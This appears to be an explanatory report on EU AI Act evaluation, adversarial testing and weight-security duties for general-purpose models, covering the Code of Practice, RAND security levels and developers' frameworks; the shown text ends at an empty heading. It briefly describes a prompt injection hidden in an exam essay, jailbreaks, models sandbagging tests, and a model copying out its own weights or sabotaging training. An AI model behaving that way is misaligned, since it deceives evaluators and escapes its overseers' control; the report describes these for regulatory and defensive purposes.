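# Evaluation, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for general-purpose AI models, and where they overlap

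## What the rules require, of whom and from when

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind Claude and GPT, can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The law, most fully in the European Union, now requires the developers of the most capable of these models to evaluate them, test them against attack and protect them from theft. A company that builds a product on another developer's model can face duties of its own. In sensitive fields such as education and hiring, the product must give accurate results, work reliably under imperfect conditions and resist attack. The two sets of duties share much of their vocabulary and some of their test methods. Whether a company could use one test result for several duties depends first on which duties apply to the model and which apply to the product.

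The main law is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it in its overview *AI Act* as the first comprehensive AI law worldwide. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. In July 2026 an amendment postponed a large part of the Act, so many guides to it now give the wrong dates.

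### Models, systems and their providers

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A model consists mainly of weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run it. A system is a working product built around one or more models. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The Commission also counts AI agents, which take actions as well as answer, as systems because they have an interface. Since an agent typically contains a general-purpose model, both sets of rules can apply to it.

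The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computation. A model can meet both criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them, because the classification ultimately depends on how general its abilities are.

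A much smaller group of models carries "systemic risk". These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it cannot cite safeguards such as trained refusals or output filters as a reason to leave the category, because the Commission considers the risk the model would present without them.

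The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. A downstream provider builds a system on another company's model. For example, a firm might sell schools a program that marks exam essays using a general-purpose model rented from a large developer. The developer is the provider of the model, and the firm is the downstream provider of the system. A school that only uses the program is a deployer under the Act.

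Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the modification must use more than a third of the relevant compute threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The Commission says few modifications currently use that much. A firm that does ordinary fine-tuning on a large model to mark essays would remain a provider of a system only.

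### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The essay-marking program also shows what the three qualities in Article 15 of the Act mean. Accuracy is how often the output is correct for the intended task, by a stated measure. If experienced teachers mark 1,000 essays and the program gives the same grade on 900 of them, it is 90 per cent accurate by that measure. (Another measure, such as the average distance between the two grades, could make the same program look better or worse.)

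Robustness is how well a model maintains its behaviour when inputs or conditions change. For example, a model that grades essays should give two essays of the same merit the same grade, even if one was scanned at an angle or has every third word misspelled.

Cybersecurity is protection against deliberate interference. Suppose a model marks essays, and a pupil adds a line to one, in white letters on white paper, telling the model to award full marks. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model reads. A secure program ignores the line and marks the essay.

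According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), robustness in the legal sense concerns unintended disturbances, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. Machine learning researchers commonly use "robustness" for both, so a lawyer would class their results on "adversarial robustness" as cybersecurity. Anyone who wants to use a technical result as legal evidence first has to work out which legal term it falls under.

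### Which duty falls on whom

Article 15 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, not for models themselves. In the European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the official wording, four of the five paragraphs apply to "high-risk AI systems", and the other gives the Commission the task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. The article is easy to misread as a duty on models because its title, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", matches what model developers routinely measure. Its last paragraph also mentions model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) and inputs that cause "the AI model to make a mistake", but only because the model is a part of the system through which things can go wrong.

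AI systems are high-risk if they are for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as marking exams, sorting job applications or scoring credit. Certain AI systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, are also high-risk. The system's provider must ensure that it meets Article 15. In the example, the provider is the firm with the marking program, even though most of the program's accuracy comes from a model that the firm did not train and cannot inspect.

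The model's developer still has to give the firm what it needs to answer for the accuracy of the essay marks, though these duties don't make the developer itself answerable for it. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its size, to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, follow a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The 2026 amendment also rewrote Article 25(4). The amended text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and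 other assistance that the system's provider needs. The amendment made a breach of that duty punishable by a fine.

Evaluation, adversarial testing and protection come in with Article 55, and only for models with systemic risk. Under the four points of its first paragraph, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out with the Act's definitions, the provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave, so as to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
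- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These points do not specify which protocols to use, how much testing to do or what level of protection to provide. Providers can show that they comply by relying on the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's official statement of reasons, adds that evaluation should happen in particular before the model first goes on the market, and that the testers may be the developer's own staff or independent outsiders. It also states that the duties apply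 whether the developer offers the model by itself or inside a product.

So one company can have both sets of duties. A developer that builds an exam-marking product on its largest model must satisfy Article 55 for the model and Article 15 for the product. The AI Office would supervise the model and, since the amendment, would also supervise the product instead of a national authority, with some exceptions.

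Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 55 contains no explicit duty of robustness, and that models without systemic risk have no robustness or cybersecurity duty at all. Adversarial testing under point (a) partly addresses this, but its stated purpose is to find systemic risks, and marking crookedly scanned essays too harshly is far from a systemic risk. Article 55 also contains no accuracy requirement. Most products are not high-risk either. The Commission cites an estimate from when it proposed the Act that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements under it. A recipe chatbot built on a modest general-purpose model must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and the model's developer must keep the required documentation, but the AI Act does not require either company to test for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

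### Three meanings of "security"

The word "security" covers three different aims in these rules, and a test for one of them can be worthless for another.

One aim of the rules, and the core of point (d) in Article 55, is to protect the model's weights. The weights are files, and a thief who copies them can run the model on other machines, beyond the reach of the developer's filters and monitoring. Checking this protection means examining the developer's buildings, networks, access rights and staff, and doesn't require querying the model. The Commission counts a serious breach of this kind, including one in which a model copies out its own weights, as an incident that the provider must report under point (c).

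An attacker can also manipulate a model's behaviour through its input, without touching the weights, by using a prompt injection like the pupil's white line or a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For high-risk systems, Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. For models with systemic risk, the duty to resist manipulation comes mainly from the adversarial testing in point (a). The border with the cybersecurity duty in point (d) is blurred, because Recital 115, as Nolte and colleagues note, mentions the circumvention of safeguards, alongside theft and leakage, as something cybersecurity protection for these models should take into account.

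A model with strong cyber capability can find flaws in other people's software and help a user break in. Article 55(1) has no separate point for this risk, but point (b) covers it because the Act defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable harm to "public security" that can spread at scale. Article 15 has no equivalent because it concerns attacks on the system, not attacks that someone carries out with it.

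A model can do well on one of these three and badly on another. A well-guarded data centre doesn't stop a clever prompt from manipulating the model, and a bribed employee can still steal the weights of a model that withstands every known jailbreak. A model whose weights are secure can also be dangerous because it follows its user's instructions, if the user intends a crime. Whoever steals the weights can also remove the safeguards, so good results on resistance to manipulation mean little after a theft.

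### When each duty starts

The duties on models in Articles 53 and 55 came first. They have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that day. For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to providers about compliance. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to a summary from that month by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

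The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on that same day in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the national authorities and the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late. The Commission had first proposed to start the rules when the standards were ready, or by a set date at the latest. The final text makes those latest dates the start dates, 16 months after the original date for the listed uses and 12 months after it for regulated products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the legislators split the amendment off from a larger package so that it would arrive in time. It was signed on 8 July 2026, published on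 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The amendment did not change the dates for the duties on models.

| Date | Requirement | Object | Duty-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy, training summary (Article 53) | General-purpose models new to the market from this date | Provider of the model |
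| 2 August 2025 | Evaluation and adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity (Article 55) | Models with systemic risk new to the market from this date | Provider of the model |
| 27 July 2026 | None new for models; Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force and postpones the high-risk rules | The AI Act itself | – |
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 53 and 55 become enforceable, with fines | Models already subject to them | Provider of the model, answerable to the AI Office |
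| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 and 55 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Provider of the model |
| 2 December 2027 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Article 15) and the other high-risk rules | Systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III | Provider of the system |
| 2 August 2028 | The same high-risk rules | High-risk systems under the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices | Provider of the system |

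Machinery is a special case because the amendment moved it to the part of Annex I where sectoral law governs. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

Two transitional rules are more lenient than the table suggests. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces both from the consolidated Act. One gives models from before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model, whatever its name. A release that a company advertises as new in late 2026 may therefore still count as an older model, with its duties not yet due. Outsiders often cannot tell, because the relevant details of the training are unpublished.

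The rule for systems is looser still. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and its maker may keep selling units of the same type. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The design-change test works tolerably for a lift or an infusion pump, but poorly for a program whose maker may replace the underlying model every few months. Whether such a program comes under the Act will depend largely on whether the authorities regard the replacement as a significant design change.

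## How the EU Code of Practice turns the evaluation duty into tests

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two criteria can conflict, because a protocol becomes standard after many people have used it for a while, and by then it may be out of date for the newest models. The Act does not name a protocol, and point (b), on assessing and mitigating systemic risks, is no more specific.

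The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, closes part of this gap. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which the Commission says involved more than 1,400 participants. The evaluation duty is covered in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter describes a process for the provider to follow with each model and sets quality standards for the tests involved. It names no mandatory benchmark either, and it sets no pass mark.

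The chapter covers the Act's state-of-the-art requirement in much more detail than its standardisation requirement. Its glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers generally accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront beyond best practice. A provider that runs the same tests as all its competitors therefore meets best practice, but this is not enough where the chapter calls for the state of the art. The provider may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

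### From training run to release

When a developer that has signed the Code trains a model more capable than any it has sold before, it first needs a Safety and Security Framework. This document explains how the company assesses and limits systemic risk in all its models. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

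METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote it from the standpoint of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain. METR cautions that the template may not fully adhere to the Code and that its safeguards may be insufficient for the risks they address. But it does include actual thresholds, which the Code leaves to the developer.

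During training, the developer runs light, often automated tests at trigger points it has chosen and justified in advance. METR's template suggests a test at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before the model gets new tools. These tests need not meet the chapter's standards for evaluations. They show the developer whether to bring forward the full assessment, which must in any case take place before release.

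The full assessment starts with a list of risks that always includes four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. The developer considers several sources of such risks, including what the model can do, what it tends to do (such as making things up) and the conditions of its release (such as the number of users).

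For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One of METR's examples for cyberattacks is a ransomware gang that uses a model to choose its targets, break into their networks and strike several of them at once. The scenario determines whose skills and tools the testers have to match.

The next step is the analysis. The developer gathers information that doesn't depend on the particular model, for example from incident databases, expert interviews and studies of what rival models can do. It also evaluates the model itself, and part of that testing must be open-ended so that it can reveal behaviour nobody thought to look for. The developer then models the path from the model's abilities to the harm in the scenario, and estimates how probable and how severe that harm is. The chapter allows this estimate to take different forms, such as a range of percentages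 combined with a range of damages in euros, or the single word "moderate".

The developer compares the outcome with its own acceptance criteria. For the four fixed risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. In METR's template, a model reaches one cyber tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the template's fictional company must be able to protect the weights from most thieves. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced cyber functions, monitor for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer must also add a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed. It could act as if the model had reached the eight-hour tier once the model can solve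 four-hour challenges.

The developer may go ahead only if the risks are found acceptable, both individually and together. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and start again from the list of risks. No step requires the AI Office's approval.

That gives the developer's own criteria a great deal of weight. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. According to METR's changelog, the final Code dropped the third draft's duty to define acceptance criteria in advance. CSET therefore seems too optimistic to take some comfort in the idea that providers must define the tiers beforehand and so can't adjust them to suit a launch. The final Code keeps only the two-week deadline for the framework and a rule that every later change must come with a date and an explanation. A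 developer can still move a tier, but the AI Office will find out.

Companies have so far been vague when left to set their own limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and are stricter than the Code, so a low score does not mean that a company is in breach of it. The scores also measure written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, the Code gives providers the most discretion in defining risk tolerance, where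 these frameworks were weak.

### What counts as a proper test

An appendix to the chapter sets the standards for evaluations in the full assessment. The basic standard is scientific rigour, which the chapter breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means the result is correct for the test setting. A single run of a public benchmark is unlikely to meet this standard. The questions may have been in the training data, in which case the score partly measures memory. A single run also doesn't show how much the score would change with another prompt or a second attempt. The benchmark can also be too small. A model that solves 18 of 40 tasks scores 45 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 30 to 60 per cent. If the developer's risk tier starts at 50 per cent, this result can't show that the model is below it.

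External validity means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. The developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and by using varied environments. It can't report a score from a simplified practice network as proof of what the model could do to a hospital. METR similarly cautions that scores on the benchmarks it suggests don't clearly map onto the capacity for real-world harm.

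Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and settings. A score from an in-house test that no outsider can inspect doesn't qualify. Instead of publishing the test, the developer can share the data and code securely with the AI Office, which is sensible when the test questions would help an attacker.

The next standard, elicitation, concerns how hard testers try to draw out the model's full ability. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the scenario, and give the model the tools it would have in expected use. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Under METR's template, testers fine-tune the model, try a version without trained refusals, and let it work on a task until its results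 level off or the run costs as much as a skilled human would. A developer would not meet this standard by testing the ordinary chat product under a tight time limit and counting every refusal as an inability.

It also limits what else the result can be used for. The firm from the earlier example, which sells a program for marking essays, needs to know how the released model behaves on ordinary essays. The test measures the most that a version without refusals can do on hacking tasks, and the firm can't buy that version.

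Tests of safeguards are closer to what the firm needs, because they concern the protections of the released product. The chapter requires the developer to find out whether its safeguards hold up under attack, for example by jailbreaks or by fine-tuning that strips out the refusals. Asking a model a list of plainly harmful questions and counting the refusals would not be enough, since a real attacker would rephrase them. For a model that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, METR's template demands that thousands of hours of attacks fail to produce a universal jailbreak, one that gets past the safeguards in general. (How released models do in such tests is a separate matter.)

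A developer must do more of this testing the more its case for release relies on the safeguards. If it argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous, it needs to do little of it. The Code's general rule on evaluations mentions red-teaming and other adversarial methods only as examples of what a developer might use. Article 55(1)(a) of the Act, however, requires adversarial testing of every model with systemic risk. A signatory that did no adversarial testing because its model seemed harmless could perhaps defend this under the Code, but hardly under the Act.

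The remaining standards cover people and resources. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. The qualifications the chapter suggests are a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. Teams must also have enough computing power and engineering help, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings. The chapter considers at least 20 business days of evaluation time appropriate for most risks and methods.

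### Evaluators from outside

For each systemic risk, the developer must use qualified outside evaluators as well as its own testers. The outside evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach their own conclusions. This excludes a subsidiary, and probably also a consultancy that earns most of its income from the developer. These evaluators are entitled to the same kind of access, information and time as the internal team. The developer may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's responses without their permission.

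There are two exceptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The other applies if the developer looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none who were qualified. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office. How often developers will use this second exception depends on how many evaluators meet the requirements, which include significant expertise in the particular risk and proper information security.

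After release, the developer must offer free access to an adequate number of outside evaluators, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against those who test responsibly and publish what they find, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators whose findings are unwelcome, which contracts between developers and testers don't always do.

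### What the developer must write down

Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. For models with systemic risk, this includes the evaluation strategies and results. The Code splits the documentation between two chapters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the standard form in the Transparency chapter covers the model's architecture, training, data, energy use and intended uses. The Safety and Security chapter adds detailed descriptions of the evaluations and safeguards, which the developer keeps for at least ten years and gives to the AI Office on request.

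The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, even if the Office has not requested it. Only national security laws can justify redactions. The report contains a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It also includes every evaluation result that matters for understanding the risks, with an explanation of how the testers ran and scored each test, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores where a comparison exists.

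A few requirements make it harder to hide a weak evaluation behind a good summary. The developer's report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An official reading them could notice that a model failed a task because the test software crashed. The developer must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, so that the AI Office can see how much of the claimed safety comes from the safeguards. The developer must also include reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

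If the AI Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline. In the meantime, the developer supplies an interim version with the reasons for release and any important changes in the risk landscape. A model can therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged or the developer will release a stronger model in less than a month. It must also update the report whenever something seriously undermines the case for release, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or a better test method. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market.

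Very little of this reaches the public. The developer publishes a summary of the framework and the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and CSET criticises the chapter for this. Under the Transparency chapter, the firm with the marking program can ask for the documentation it needs and should normally have it within 14 days, but the Code gives it no right to the Model Report. The firm may therefore never learn of a test in that report that would help it meet its own duties.

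### When a similar model needs less testing

A developer that releases a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model doesn't have to repeat every evaluation. It can classify the new model as similarly safe or safer by comparing it with a reference model, one risk at a time. A model might qualify as similarly safe on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

The reference model must have gone through the full process, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well, and it can assume this for its own models. For another company's model, it needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights, so a newcomer can't use a competitor's closed model as its reference. There must also be no other reason to think the reference model's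 risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. It must not create any materially different scenario of harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from negligible measurement error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must not know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. A new flagship model will hardly ever meet all three, because its developer built it to score higher.

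If a model qualifies, its developer can skip external evaluation of the risk in question, both before and after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly updates are not required either. The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in the Model Report. METR's template also allows lighter internal evaluations, which the chapter's text at most implies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the testing it skipped.

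The rule is weak on older models. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process, so a chain of comparisons may start from a model that nobody tested to these standards. The only protection is that there must be no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable, but poor testing would turn up few such reasons.

### What a signature is worth

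Signing the Code doesn't prove that a provider complies with the Act. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard comes out. Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume compliance until someone shows otherwise. The Act gives the Code no such presumption, although CSET says it does. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by the drafters Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

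CSET also expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. The original law (European Union, 2024) allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU in this way, but the 2026 amendment removed that option from Article 56(6). The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, had already found this Code adequate in 2025.

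Signatories get easier supervision. The European Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, according to its *General FAQ* (2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that they will probably also face smaller fines. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would not treat a signatory as in breach merely because it had not yet put everything into practice. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, and companies then decide whether to sign the new text.

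The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed in full, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. For many of the others, the Safety and Security chapter probably has no practical effect, since its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk. xAI signed only this chapter, so it is in the same position as the full signatories on evaluation but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. TechInformed noted that no company based in China was on the list.

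A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as one that has. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain why they are adequate. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. If Meta had a better way of testing for a given risk than the Code's, it could use that instead, but it would have to explain why it was adequate.

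Meta called the Code too restrictive, and xAI criticized the chapters it didn't sign for "overreach". The Commission rejects the complaint that the Code exceeds the Act, saying that the Code is voluntary, creates no obligations and only helps providers meet those they already have. This is legally correct, but in practice a company that refuses to sign is still expected to measure itself against the Code.

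Whether the chapter goes further than the Act depends on the provision. The critics have their clearest case on outside evaluation, where the Act's recital allows internal or independent testing but the Code requires both, with exceptions. The requirement to assess models still in training has a firmer basis in the Act, because Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from development. The Code's requirements on adversarial testing are arguably weaker than the Act's. METR's changelog also shows that between the third draft and the final version, the drafters cut back some duties, such as publication, and added others, such as considering a model's overall risk as well as each risk separately.

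## How the Code protects model weights from theft

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. The adequate level depends on who might attack. Under Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice therefore starts by setting a Security Goal, which names the attackers it means to stop. The developer then applies the measures needed to meet that goal until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

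The developer's security goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what the model can do now and may soon be able to do. The Code sets no minimum beyond that, so the developer decides how much skill and money to assume attackers have. A goal of stopping only amateur hackers would be too low for a model that criminals or foreign intelligence services want.

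### From the office network to the weights

Appendix 4 of the chapter lists security objectives, such as preventing unauthorised copying, and a way of achieving each. A developer may use a different method if it achieves the same objective and the developer explains the change to the AI Office.

To stop outside thieves, the Code first requires ordinary office security: email filters against phishing, multi-factor login, rules on USB sticks and regular software updates. It also requires measures specific to the weights. The developer must keep a register of every device that holds a copy, encrypt the copies in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only in temporary memory. Where appropriate, it must use confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates the data from the rest of the machine while processing them. The developer must also restrict entry to the data centre to people whose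 work requires it, and regularly inspect the site for intruders and unknown devices.

Staff and programs still need to use the weights, for example to answer customers, so the Code also requires "hardened" interfaces. The developer must approve each person and program with access, recheck those approvals at least every six months, review the interface software for flaws, and use methods such as limiting how fast data can leave. Speed limits help because the weights are large. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. The experts interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

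To protect against insiders, the Code requires background checks on staff and contractors who could access the weights, training in recognising threats, and checks of the training data for tampering. It also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy out its own weights or sabotage its training, so the developer must isolate it in a sandbox.

### RAND's five levels

The Code mentions RAND's report as guidance that developers can compare their security measures against, but doesn't grade security itself. The report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop.

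| Level | Attackers | Security tests that the level adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Internal reviews | – |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | External reviews, rewards for reported flaws | – |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; mock attacks by an elite outside team | 2 |
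| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Manual and automated attempts to extract the weights | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Active search for unknown flaws in the developer's systems | 8 |

RAND based the levels on 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. Their opinions on levels 4 and 5 ranged from thinking that level 3 measures would stop everyone to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

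A developer can't claim a particular RAND level just by following Appendix 4. The appendix includes confidential computing and integrity tests of staff, which RAND introduces only at level 4. But it calls for regular independent security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, while RAND requires external reviews from level 2.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 specialists who work for years with up to a billion dollars. It would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, and would limit outgoing data so tightly that large transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. That could rule out training one model across several sites. The goal is for developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, mainly to protect models that can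 almost fully automate AI research. But the draft also quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI may be only one to two years away from autonomously building its successor, so such models may arrive before developers reach level 5.

A competitor or a foreign state could also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scale to this knowledge, some of which can leak in a short conversation. Appendix 4 concentrates on the weights and does much less to protect this knowledge.

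### What Google and Anthropic aim for

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each of its dangerous-capability thresholds. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, mass manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of a research team.

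These are recommendations to the whole industry. Google doesn't claim to have reached any of the levels, though it says its security may often exceed them. It adopts RAND's goals but not RAND's lists of measures, so outsiders would find "2+" hard to check. It may also accept a lower level if that matches the security of other companies' similar models. If every developer relied on that clause, the least careful one would set the standard. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes level 2+ as a higher bar for misuse risks but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

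Google concedes that states might want a model with strong cyber capability, but argues that automated defence could reduce the harm from a theft and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much. METR's template for a safety framework is stricter and requires RAND's security level 3 for models that can solve eight-hour hacking challenges.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, says Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. This is close to RAND's level 3 but falls short on insiders. Anthropic says that no frontier developer meets the higher bar. Its ten controls include two-person approval for access to the weights, limits on outgoing data and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud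 accounts. Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six.

The company doesn't expect this to remain enough. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) expects that the world's best-resourced attackers may at some point target it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that the company's scaling policy also mentions RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the industry. If Anthropic's Security Goal under the Code has the same scope as the risk report, the AI Office will have to decide whether a goal that excludes sophisticated insiders satisfies a rule that expressly mentions insiders, and whether states already count as "expected" attackers.

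### What the security tests can show

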